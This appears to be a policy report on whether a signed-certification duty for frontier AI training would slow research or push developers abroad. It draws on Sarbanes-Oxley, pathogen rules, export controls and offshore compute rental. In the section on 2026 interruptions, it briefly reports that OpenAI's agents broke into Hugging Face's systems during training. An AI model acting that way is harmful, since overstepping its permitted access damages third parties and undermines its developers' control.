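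Both Section 404 studies suggest that litigation risk makes companies more cautious. Gao and Zhang found that patents fell further where this risk was high, and Albuquerque and Zhu found that companies with less of it invested more after complying. For public companies, the risk comes mostly from shareholder lawsuits. A drafter who wants to limit caution should avoid giving private parties a right to sue over a false declaration, even if the criminal offence is narrow.

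Albuquerque and Zhu also describe the mechanism that earlier authors proposed. A risky project makes a company's controls more likely to fail, and the company must disclose the failure, which can lower its share price or lead to a lawsuit. Managers avoid the project to avoid the disclosure. The effect should be weaker under the narrow clause in the worked case, because the signer certifies a count of operations, and ambition doesn't make a run harder to count. But if a team invents a training method that the official counting rules do not cover, the signer will have to guess, and may prefer that the team use an older method. The verifier could reduce this problem by answering questions about new methods within a few days.

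### Research on dangerous pathogens

The closest scientific precedent is the US regulation of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could do the most harm if released. It began after Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria in 1995. As Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, no law at the time stopped anyone from acquiring them. A 1996 law led to rules on transfers between laboratories. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, the USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose. A 2002 act added registration, inspections and security checks on staff.

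*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compares the number of papers published per million dollars of American research funding before and after 2002. It covers the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium, as a comparison. Morse gives the figures. The last column below divides each decline by the decline for *Klebsiella*.

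| Subject | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to the unregulated bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | 1 |

Accounts of the comparison differ. Graber reported in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that output per dollar stayed the same for the unregulated bacterium. If so, the whole rise in cost for anthrax and Ebola would need another explanation.

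The rules are unlikely to account for all of the slowdown. Funding for select agents rose sharply after 2001, and a sudden increase pays for buildings, equipment and new staff before it produces papers. The number of papers and researchers in the field grew. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) notes that scientists did not leave in the large numbers expected, and that no small group of institutions came to control access to the work. But authors left and joined the field faster than before, a change that Dias and colleagues did not see among those who studied the unregulated bacterium.

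Much of the extra burden also came from measures that a certification duty would not involve. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that laboratories had to pay for guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an American army laboratory, said that clearance to enter its highest-security area took about a month in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months to reach even the less secure laboratory where training began, though the army adds rules of its own. The paperwork is a closer parallel to a certification duty. Scientists had to record precise volumes even when they moved a few drops from one container to another, and some told the study's lead researcher, Elizabeth Casman, that this doubled the time their work took. A signer who demanded a separate record for each of a developer's 1,000 smaller runs would make a similar mistake.

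The best direct evidence of fear is *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety* (Sutton 2009). The survey was sent to 509 leaders of biodefence projects in 2007 and 2008, and 198 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, 64 per cent rated their worry about accidentally breaking the rules and damaging their careers at 3 or more. For worry about injury or death at work, 84 per cent chose 3 or less, although many of them handled deadly organisms. The contrast is weaker than these figures suggest, because both include people who chose 3 and anxious researchers may have been more likely to reply. Still, 59 per cent said they would use an anonymous legal hotline. Nearly all respondents (93 per cent) wanted the government to regulate select agents, and large majorities asked for more specific rules on training.

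Ronald Atlas, who led the American Society for Microbiology, explained the anxiety in Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, saying scientists were used to rules that gave them "30 days to correct a situation, not years in jail". The narrow clause in the worked case allows 30 days to correct honest errors and reserves prison for lies. Sutton's results suggest the drafter would also have to explain this clearly to team leaders, since the researchers she surveyed feared accidental violations even though the main possession offence required knowledge.

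Caution also changed what scientists chose to study. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed researchers, safety staff and companies about the pathogen rules. Interviewees said that delays led some researchers to switch to unregulated topics, and that some institutions gave up select-agent work because of the cost. Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people, could not tell how common these responses were, and found little or no quantitative data on indirect effects.

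They found that an estimate of the burden should include every project that somebody reviews, even if most turn out to be outside the rules, and the work of documenting exemptions. In the worked case, a developer with six reportable runs a year might have to review 1,066.

### Sharing knowledge with foreign researchers

Export controls can also slow research because they cover shared knowledge as well as goods. The rules exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, which protects most university work but little of a private AI developer's work. Few measurements of the resulting delay exist, so the pathogen rules again provide the nearest evidence.

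Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited collaboration between American and foreign authors, but the published result is more mixed. Joint papers with foreign scientists became more common for Ebola and less common only for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Some American laboratories dropped certain foreign partners while working more closely with others. The decline in anthrax collaboration is odd because the rules should have had the least effect on work without dangerous bacteria. Excessive caution could explain it, but so could a shift in funding.

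Foreign partners can be cautious too. Hensley's laboratory had spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from a German institute that had studied the body of an American soldier. She said other countries had copied the American laws and become hesitant to share. Berger and colleagues heard that many institutions had cut their visiting-scientist programmes because each visitor needed vetting.

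A certification duty would not forbid anyone to share knowledge, so most of this slowdown would come only from export controls. The exception is a training run that two developers carry out together in different countries. Each signer would depend on the other company's count of operations, and a nervous signer might cancel the project. The agreement could solve this by having each signer certify the operations on their own company's chips and name the partner, so that the verifier can add the two figures.

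### One developer's year

Delaying an experiment slows research most when later experiments depend on its results. In the worked case, suppose the longest chain of dependent work at one developer contains one reportable run of 73 days, eight near-limit runs of 22 days each and forty smaller runs of two days each. These runs take 329 days, and planning and analysis take the remaining 36 days of the year. The developer's other runs take place alongside this chain, so delays to them matter less.

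If every run must wait for sign-off, review time is added to the 365 days. Suppose a review takes ten days for a reportable run, three for a near-limit run and one for a smaller run. The chain then takes 10 + 24 + 40 = 74 days longer, an increase of about 20 per cent. More than half of the delay comes from the smaller runs, which the agreement was not meant to affect.

The developer has a strong reason to avoid leaving its chips idle. If the 16,000 chips for a reportable run cost $500 million and last four years, each idle day costs about $340,000. The developer could use the chips for other work, but it would still lose time on the research it cares about most.

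Developers can instead prepare each sign-off while the previous run is still training. A reviewer needs to know how many chips the run will use, for how long, and which saved parameters it will start from. Engineers can usually settle these before they know the details of the experiment. If nine in ten reviews finish on time and the tenth delays its run by the full length of the review, the chain of runs loses about seven days instead of 74. If the developer's software counts the smaller runs automatically and nobody reviews them by hand, the loss falls to between three and four days.

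This arrangement takes little staff time. Five days of work on each reportable run and one on each near-limit run come to 90 working days a year. If twenty team leaders each spend half a day on a quarterly letter, that adds 40 days, for a total of a little over half of one person's working year.

Caution could then delay research more than paperwork does. If teams abandoned one near-limit run in ten under the broad clause and learned the same thing from smaller experiments that take twice as long, this would add about 18 days over the eight near-limit runs in the chain. Under the narrow clause, they might abandon only one in fifty, which would add about four days.

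| | Runs wait for sign-off | Sign-off prepared in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Broad clause | 92 days (25%) | 25 days (7%) |
| Narrow clause | 78 days (21%) | 11 days (3%) |

These inputs are all invented, and the review times could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the order of the results is fairly stable. Preparing the sign-off in parallel saves 67 days under either clause, while narrowing the offence saves 14. The choice of clause also affects how easily sign-off can be done in parallel. The narrow clause requires one certificate a year and allows corrections, so the signer doesn't need to delay any run. Under the broad clause, a cautious chief executive who has to vouch for the models' safety would want to see every plan before training begins.

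The agreement could protect the parallel arrangement by stating that no run has to wait for a signature. A developer's lawyers could still impose a wait, but signers would find it easier to overrule them.

### The interruptions of 2026

AI developers experienced some sudden delays in 2026. According to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls when Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, which forced the company to disable it. The White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, and both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. Thomas, writing on 30 July, placed these events in the past two months, so the suspension lasted less than two months.

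OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, this time planning to resume only when it was confident that it had further safeguards in place.

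Under the narrow clause with parallel sign-off, the developer in the worked case would lose about 11 days a year, slightly less than in OpenAI's August pause. Under the broad clause with runs waiting for sign-off, it would lose 92 days, more than in the Fable 5 suspension and that pause combined. But the certification delay would recur every year, whereas the developers and the government could hope that the 2026 interruptions were exceptional.

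The interruptions also affected different kinds of work. The Fable 5 suspension withdrew a finished model from customers, which costs revenue but does not necessarily delay the next training run. The training pauses are a closer comparison for research, though each covered only part of a company's training. A sudden pause is harder to plan around than a review of known length, so each day lost to a pause probably does more damage than a day lost to review.

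Thomas proposes replacing such improvised restrictions with an industry body under government supervision, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Safety officers at each developer would sign off evaluations, and the body could require them to hold a licence. Models would have to pass the evaluations before deployment, including deployment inside the company. Because the officers would sign after training, they could delay a model's use but not the run that produced it. A certification duty that covers only completed runs also has the advantage of not delaying training.

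Good records might shorten an interruption. If a government halts a developer's work because it doesn't know what its chips have been used for, the developer could answer within days if its signer already has counted logs and signed letters from every team. Reconstructing a year of computing jobs could take months. The records would help less if the government is worried about how a model behaves, which was the reason for OpenAI's pauses.

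## Whether companies moved after Sarbanes-Oxley and after export controls

When people say that a rule drove companies abroad, they may mean that the companies moved their stock listings to another country, moved production (the work and the people who do it), or stayed at home and lost sales to foreign rivals.

In the worked case, a developer that moved its share listing from New York to London would train on the same chips and send the verifier the same six declarations a year. If it moved its reportable runs to a non-party, the verifier would lose six of the 60 declarations it expects. If it stayed but its customers switched to a developer in a non-party, the six declarations would keep arriving while more and more training took place where the verifier could not observe it.

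To judge how much an old case reveals about the likely effects of a new duty, a drafter can ask how costly it was to move, whether the rule still applied to companies that left, whether foreign substitutes were ready, and whether people moved or only sales did.

### Foreign companies and American stock exchanges

*Sarbanes-Oxley and the Competitive Position of U.S. Stock Markets* (Jickling, 2007), a Congressional Research Service report, describes critics who argued that the rising cost of regulation gave companies a reason to list abroad or leave the public markets. According to *United States Securities Regulation and Foreign Private Issuers* (Woo, 2011), the three main American exchanges' share of the equity that companies raised on public markets worldwide fell from 28.8 per cent in 2002 to 23.0 per cent in 2009. That share could have fallen because exchanges elsewhere were growing, even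 if no companies left.

Foreign companies with shares on an American exchange are the obvious group to study. Sarbanes-Oxley gave them no general exemption, so their chief executives and finance chiefs had to sign the same certifications as those at American companies. They could also leave the American exchange without moving any operations, since their shares already traded at home.

Until 2007, however, foreign companies could not easily leave US markets. A company could take its shares off the exchange, but it still had to file reports with the SEC until it deregistered. To deregister, it generally needed fewer than 300 shareholders living in the United States. Counting them meant looking through the accounts of brokers and banks around the world, as Hostak, Karaoglu and colleagues (2007) explain in *An Examination of the Impact of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. In March 2007 the SEC adopted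 Rule 12h-6, which let a foreign company deregister if less than 5 per cent of the trading in its shares took place in the United States.

Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2010), in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?*, counted 141 foreign companies that voluntarily deregistered from major American exchanges between 2002 and 2008. In mid-2006, 780 foreign companies had shares on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. Sixty-six companies left in the five years or so before the new rule and 75 in the 21 months after it. In June 2007, the month the rule took effect, 28 deregistered. The median company that left under the new rule had 19 times the assets of the median company that left before it.

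Departures jumped in 2007, when a rule change made it easier for companies to deregister, although Sarbanes-Oxley itself did not change. The jump was brief, as only 18 companies deregistered in 2008, and Doidge and colleagues found 13 in 2009 up to mid-December. The old deregistration rule had evidently held back some companies that wanted to leave, but not very many.

Doidge and colleagues found that the companies that left had slower sales growth than those that stayed, and were returning money to investors instead of raising it. How a company's share price moved when Congress passed the law did not predict whether it would leave, although critics of the law would expect the companies it hurt most to leave first. These findings fit what economists call the bonding theory, in which a foreign company accepts strict American rules to reassure investors and raise money cheaply. A company that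 no longer needs new money gains little from the reassurance.

The theory doesn't explain every departure. British Airways, Air France and Bayer were among those that left, and Doidge and colleagues concede that such companies may well need outside money again. They also found that companies whose shares had suffered when the law passed benefited more from the 2007 rule, as the critics would predict.

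Hostak and colleagues compared foreign companies that left US stock exchanges after Sarbanes-Oxley with similar ones that stayed. The companies that left had fewer independent directors, smaller boards and chief executives who owned more of the company. Their share prices fell at home when they announced they were leaving, apparently because investors thought managers were escaping supervision. The 2007 draft found no evidence that managers left to save on compliance. The published version, *An examination of the impact of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on the attractiveness* (Yang, Carr and colleagues, 2013), concluded that compliance costs also played a part, though a smaller one.

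If the same pattern held for AI developers, the first to leave would include those with the most to hide. The evidence is mixed. Doidge and colleagues found only limited signs of poor governance among the companies that left, and share prices no longer fell on average when companies announced their departure under the 2007 rule. But drafters should at least expect some developers to put protecting the signer ahead of their shareholders' interests.

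### Foreign companies that chose London instead

Companies listing abroad for the first time could avoid Sarbanes-Oxley by not listing in New York. Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, collected 1,503 foreign listings from June 1995 to June 2006, 976 on American exchanges and 527 in London. They modelled how companies chose between the two, based on size, industry, home country and other traits, and tested whether the choice changed after 2002.

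Piotroski and Srinivasan found that large companies' choice between US and London exchanges did not change after Sarbanes-Oxley. Small companies choosing between Nasdaq and the Alternative Investment Market, London's exchange for smaller firms, became less likely to choose Nasdaq. The researchers also used listing choices from before 2002 to predict where later companies would list. Nearly half of the shift towards London came from a change in the kind of company listing abroad, which would have favoured London even without the Act.

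The companies that the model predicted would list in the United States but that listed in London were worth about $36.5 billion in total. Those predicted to list in London that listed in the United States were worth about $24.6 billion, and nearly all came from emerging markets. Investors may have trusted these companies more because they had accepted the stricter law. The net loss to the United States, about $12 billion, is less than four times the value of the average company in the sample.

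Surveys suggested a larger effect. The London Stock Exchange asked 80 companies that had listed there, and 90 per cent of those that had considered the United States said Sarbanes-Oxley made London more attractive. But the exchange was marketing itself on this point, and a company could truthfully give that answer even if it would have chosen London anyway.

Piotroski and Srinivasan advise caution because London's smaller market was growing quickly for its own reasons, and the European Union was adopting common accounting standards that made a London listing cheaper for European companies. Their data also leave out companies that listed in a third country or gave up on listing abroad. *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia*, which examines share prices instead of departures, contrasts with the reassuring results for large companies. It finds that the law reduced the extra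 value investors gave to foreign companies with American listings, and that smaller and riskier companies lost most. Both results can be true, because a listing can lose some of its value and still be worth keeping.

### American companies that went private or went dark

American companies had no home exchange to return to, and section 302 kept them from escaping the law by reincorporating abroad. They could still escape it by ceasing to be public. A company "goes private" when a few investors buy out the rest and trading stops. It "goes dark" when it stops reporting to the SEC but its shares keep trading on a less regulated market.

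Engel, Hayes and Wang (2007), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and firms' going-private decisions*, found that the number of companies going private each quarter rose after the law, using data from 1998 to May 2005. Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, found no such rise from 1998 to 2004. The disagreement is largely about what to count. Companies sometimes file going-private papers only to cut the number of registered shareholders below 300, and their shares go on trading. Leuz and colleagues classify 68 such companies as "going dark" rather than going private, and say this explains the difference.

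The number of companies going dark rose. About 480 did so over the seven years, some 300 of them in 2003 and 2004. After allowing for stock market conditions and other trends, Leuz and colleagues attribute about ten departures a month to the law, or about 240 of those 300. Roughly 10,000 companies were registered with the SEC at the time, so by this estimate the law led around 2 or 3 per cent of them to leave over two years.

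Most of the companies that went private were small and struggling, and could save a significant amount of money by doing so. According to GAO, the smallest companies that had assessed their controls paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid $0.13. GAO thought the law, along with other market conditions, may have led a "relatively small number" of smaller companies to go private.

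Companies had motives besides saving money. Share prices fell by about 10 per cent on average when companies announced that they were going dark, and companies with weak boards and spare cash were more likely to do so. Few companies that went dark kept publishing information on their websites, even when it would have cost little. Leuz and colleagues suggest that some managers wanted to escape scrutiny and the new law's higher penalties. This is the closest the research comes to separating the fear of prosecution from the rest of the 2002 reforms.

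Comparing countries helps to rule out worldwide causes, such as cheap credit for buyouts. *SOX and Going-Private Decisions* (Kamar, 2009) describes a study by Kamar and two colleagues that compared changes over time in American companies with changes in foreign companies that the law did not cover. The study looked at whether the buyers of public companies were private. Small American companies became more likely to leave the public market in the year after the law, while larger ones changed little.

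None of these companies moved a factory or a laboratory. Company size is probably the best guide to how much of this would carry over to AI. A developer that owns $500 million of chips is closer to the large companies, for which the studies found little or no effect, than to a firm that can't afford its auditor. A developer also couldn't escape the certification duty by delisting its shares, because the duty depends on how much computing it uses.

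### Satellites after 1999

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket crashed just after lift-off, destroying a communications satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. Loral's engineers helped review the failure, and US investigators later concluded that the review had passed on knowledge useful for missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999.

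The move made sales slower and less certain. An American maker now needed a munitions licence even to discuss technical details with a customer or an insurer in an allied country. The law also covered foreign-made satellites, so one built in France with a single listed American part needed American permission to be shipped elsewhere. The United States has since used a similar approach with AI chips. Washington also stopped approving launches from China, which were cheap. Loral had built ChinaSat 8 for a Chinese operator but never got permission to launch it from China. Another company eventually bought the satellite and launched it on a European rocket in 2008.

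The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, designed satellites without the listed American parts and advertised them as "ITAR-free", referring to the American arms regulations. Between 2005 and 2012, Long March rockets launched about half a dozen of them for operators in China, Indonesia and Europe. The Canadian government's contractor for the Radarsat-2 observation satellite also replaced an American supplier of the spacecraft's main body with an Italian one after trouble with American export approval.

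American satellite makers lost a lot of market share, but estimates of the loss differ. In one widely quoted series, their share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83 per cent in 1999 to 50 per cent in 2008. In another, based on revenue, it fell from about 63 per cent in the late 1990s to about 42 per cent in the mid-2000s. The two series start about 20 points apart, and industry groups that wanted looser rules did much to publicise both.

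The late 1990s were also an unusually good time for American makers, who led construction of two large satellite phone networks, Iridium and Globalstar. Both networks soon went bankrupt, and the telecoms boom ended. European makers merged into stronger companies with government support, and a weak euro made their satellites cheaper between 1999 and 2002. Operators ordered only about 20 large satellites a year, so a single order could shift market share by five points.

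In a 2007 Commerce Department survey, American space companies estimated that export controls had lost them about $590 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. They estimated that complying, mostly staff and paperwork, cost about $49 million a year. The sales figure is probably too high, because companies have a reason to blame the government for lost sales. Even if the true figure is half as large, lost sales cost about six times as much as compliance. A certification duty wouldn't block sales, so the compliance cost is the relevant figure. The threat of prison doesn't explain the losses, because exporters who wilfully broke the rules could already go to prison before 1999.

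American engineers mostly stayed in the United States. Moving abroad would not have helped them much, since the munitions rules also restrict Americans who give technical help to foreign makers. European engineers did the extra work in Europe.

The substitute was also less independent of American parts than its makers claimed. In 2013 the State Department announced an $8 million settlement with Aeroflex, an American electronics company, partly over chips that had ended up in satellites launched from China. Thales Alenia said its suppliers had misinformed it, and discontinued the product line.

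A law signed in January 2013 allowed the president to take commercial satellites off the munitions list, and in November 2014 most communications satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce Department's control. The ban on exports to China stayed. Figures after 2014 can't show whether the reform helped American makers win back their market share, because orders for large satellites fell sharply within a few years and SpaceX began building its own satellites in the thousands.

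### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and a longer key takes longer to guess. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only software with keys of 40 bits or fewer, and a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible keys on about 250 idle computers. American companies often sold a weaker version of a product abroad than at home.

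Foreign programmers could write strong encryption software themselves, because the mathematics was published and a good programmer needed only an ordinary computer. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 656 foreign encryption products by December 1997. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University and Network Associates, a company that sold encryption, counted 805 products from 35 countries, with Britain and Germany making the most. At least 167 of the 805 used strong methods that American companies could not freely export.

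The surveys counted products without measuring sales, so a program with few users counted as much as a popular one. Better searching may also explain part of the increase. The growth of the internet was raising demand for security everywhere, and foreign companies would have met some of it whatever the American rules were. In 2016, sixteen years after the United States dropped most of the controls, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and two colleagues found 546 foreign products, about two-thirds of the world total in their survey. The two surveys used different methods, so they don't show that the number had fallen. But the foreign industry clearly didn't need the controls to exist.

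American companies also found ways to have the work done abroad:

- RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired two programmers in Brisbane who had already written a free encryption library.
- Sun Microsystems arranged in 1997 to sell encryption software written by Elvis+, a Russian company in which it owned a stake.
- Network Associates sold a version of the email encryption program PGP through its Dutch subsidiary in 1998. A Swiss company had produced it from source code that the makers of PGP had printed in books, because the export rules did not cover printed matter.

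All three companies stayed in the United States and paid people who already lived abroad. Some American programmers may have emigrated to work on encryption, but nobody seems to have counted them in a survey.

The rules did apply to Americans who helped foreigners write strong encryption. Officials spent months investigating whether Sun had given Elvis+ technical help, which delayed the product. They could do nothing about an Australian who had never worked for an American company. In December 1998 the United States persuaded 32 other countries to agree to limits on stronger mass-market encryption, but governments applied the agreement in their own ways and dropped most of those limits two years later.

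Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, spent about three years under criminal investigation after the program spread abroad. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. He stayed in the United States and founded a company to sell PGP that same year. One case proves little, but it shows that a long criminal investigation does not always drive a person out of the country.

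In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that export controls on encryption would cause losses of between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. A government study in 1996 had found little sign of lost sales in general-purpose software, where few customers chose a product for its encryption. In January 2000, before the five years were up, the United States allowed companies to export strong encryption after a review, so nobody can check the prediction. American companies still dominated the market for browsers and operating systems at that point.

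### The four questions answered

| Case | How costly was it to move? | Did the rule still apply to those who left? | Were foreign substitutes ready? | Did people move, or only sales? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies leaving American exchanges | High before 2007, low afterwards | Until they deregistered | Yes, their home exchanges; London for new listings | Neither; only the listing moved |
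| American companies going private or dark | Low for small companies with few registered shareholders, though share prices fell by about 10% for those going dark | No, once they stopped reporting | Not needed; they used private owners or less regulated trading at home | Neither |
| Satellites | High, because makers had to design out American parts | Yes, through American parts and American staff | Partly; European makers still relied on some American chips | Mostly sales |
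| Encryption | Low, because programmers needed only ordinary computers | Only for American code and technical help from Americans | Yes, 656 foreign products by 1997 | Sales and some new hiring abroad; few programmers are known to have left |

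## Estimating whether frontier training would move abroad

Programmers who wanted to write strong encryption outside American rules needed only an ordinary computer. A frontier training run needs thousands of scarce chips, a finished data centre that can draw as much electricity as a town, and engineers who can keep the run going for months. It also needs a great deal of money, usually from investors who expect customers to pay for the model. A developer that openly leaves the agreement must find all of this in a country outside it or bring it along.

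### Where the largest sites are

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and ranks them by IT power, the electricity available to the computers. The largest site in November 2026 could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

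| Site | Power in November 2026 (megawatts) | Planned power (megawatts) | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | below 1,531 | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | below 824 | 2,263 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate, New Mexico | below 824 | 1,750 | 2028 |
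| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | below 824 | 1,632 | 2028 |

All six are in the United States. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the first three could easily be wrong. The American lead is less likely to be an artefact of the data, because Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held for two years, the record would rise about elevenfold, and a copy of today's largest site would be far below it on opening. The copy would also be expensive, since Quartz (2026) reports an investment of more than $400 billion for about seven gigawatts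 of OpenAI's Stargate programme, or roughly $57 billion per gigawatt.

A run just above the limit in the worked case is much easier to place. An H100 chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so the 16,000 chips need about 21 megawatts, or 2 per cent of the power at New Carlisle. Singapore has an estimated 1.6 gigawatts spread over more than 70 data centres, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*, so an average one could just about power the run. The shortage of sites keeps only runs many times larger than the limit from moving abroad, and a drafter who sets a low limit can't count on it to stop the rest from moving.

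A developer also does not have to build its own data center. Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites names SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. A developer that wants to leave could look for a data center to rent abroad.

### Which countries could host a run

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent. If both joined the agreement, as Scher and colleagues intend in their draft, the remaining 15 per cent or so would be spread across other countries. Many of these, such as Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union, would probably join too.

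The most plausible hosts are countries with cheap power, ambitious plans and ties to both Washington and Beijing, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and its partners have planned a one-gigawatt site. Both countries depend on American chips. In 2024 the US government forced the Emirati company G42 to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, as a condition of continued access to Nvidia chips and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* recounts the episode. A government that accepted those terms would find it hard to stay outside an agreement led by Washington.

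South-East Asian governments are harder to predict. The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* attributes part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality, meaning its eagerness to do business with both the United States and China. A neutral country would lose little by joining an agreement that both powers support, but could lose a great deal of Chinese business by joining one that only Washington supports. Malaysia is already moving towards the kind of disclosure a verifier would want. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to report their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

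If China stayed out of the agreement, it would be the only country outside it able to host very large training runs soon. But it would be the least likely destination for American developers, because they would need a US government licence to take their best chips there and would be handing their most valuable secrets to a rival state. China's own developers would be outside the agreement from the start and would stay where they were.

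### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

Chinese companies provide the closest evidence of training moving abroad because of a rule. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the department did not specify whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips rented them nearby, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers.

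How much of this anybody has confirmed varies a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models in Singapore and Malaysia | The Financial Times, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge |
| Engineers carried training data into Malaysia on hard drives and trained models there | A Wall Street Journal investigation of June 2025 |
| ByteDance plans to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, worth over $2.5 billion | The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people; Nvidia and the operator defended the legality of such arrangements |
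| ByteDance and Alibaba sought 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand | A disclosure by the US House of Representatives in November 2026 |
| About a fifth to a quarter of China's AI computing power is rented abroad | Estimates from models |

Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* relays the Financial Times account, and CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* relays the story of the hard drives. The B200 plan may not go ahead. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani Cloud, the operator, told the Wall Street Journal it was running about $100 million of hardware, a twenty-fifth of what the plan requires. If Aolani installs the chips, they could complete a run at the worked case's limit in 32 days, even if each B200 were no faster than an H100.

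Estimates of how much of its computing power China rents differ. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the share at 23 per cent in 2026 and 32 per cent in 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) gives the institute's figures as 24 and 31 per cent. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates about a fifth. ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third in April with an older model. Cloud providers rarely reveal their customers, but the rough size is credible, and the American government took it seriously enough to write a 132-page rule against the practice in November 2026.

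In each of these cases, the companies trained where they could get chips. The Financial Times' sources said the steady shift offshore began in April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek, which had reportedly stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans, kept training in China. The Information later reported that it was also using chips smuggled into the country.

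The record of Chinese companies training abroad is poor evidence that developers would move to avoid a certification duty. Chinese companies faced a chip shortage that they could not fix by complying with rules at home, whereas a certification duty does not reduce anyone's supply of chips. Under an agreement that restricts chip exports to non-parties, a developer that moved to a non-party country to avoid signing would have less access to chips. Its home market, staff and suppliers would also stay behind.

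The record suggests that a developer can train models abroad without moving its headquarters or engineers, if the host country has data centres and chips ready. ByteDance's headquarters and most of its engineers remained in China. Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese companies can easily train models in South-East Asian data centres and then deploy them at home. The companies can rent computing power or install their own servers in a data centre owned by someone else.

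### Threats to leave, and what followed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act and would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The final Act, passed in 2024, put extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit in the worked case. OpenAI stayed, and in 2025 it signed the Act's voluntary code of practice.

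Warnings that regulation will drive AI developers away are not always empty. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its models that handle images from European users, blaming unpredictable regulation, but it didn't move any training. The EU AI Act applies to any general-purpose model that a developer puts on the European market, wherever it was trained, so moving training abroad would not have exempted Meta.

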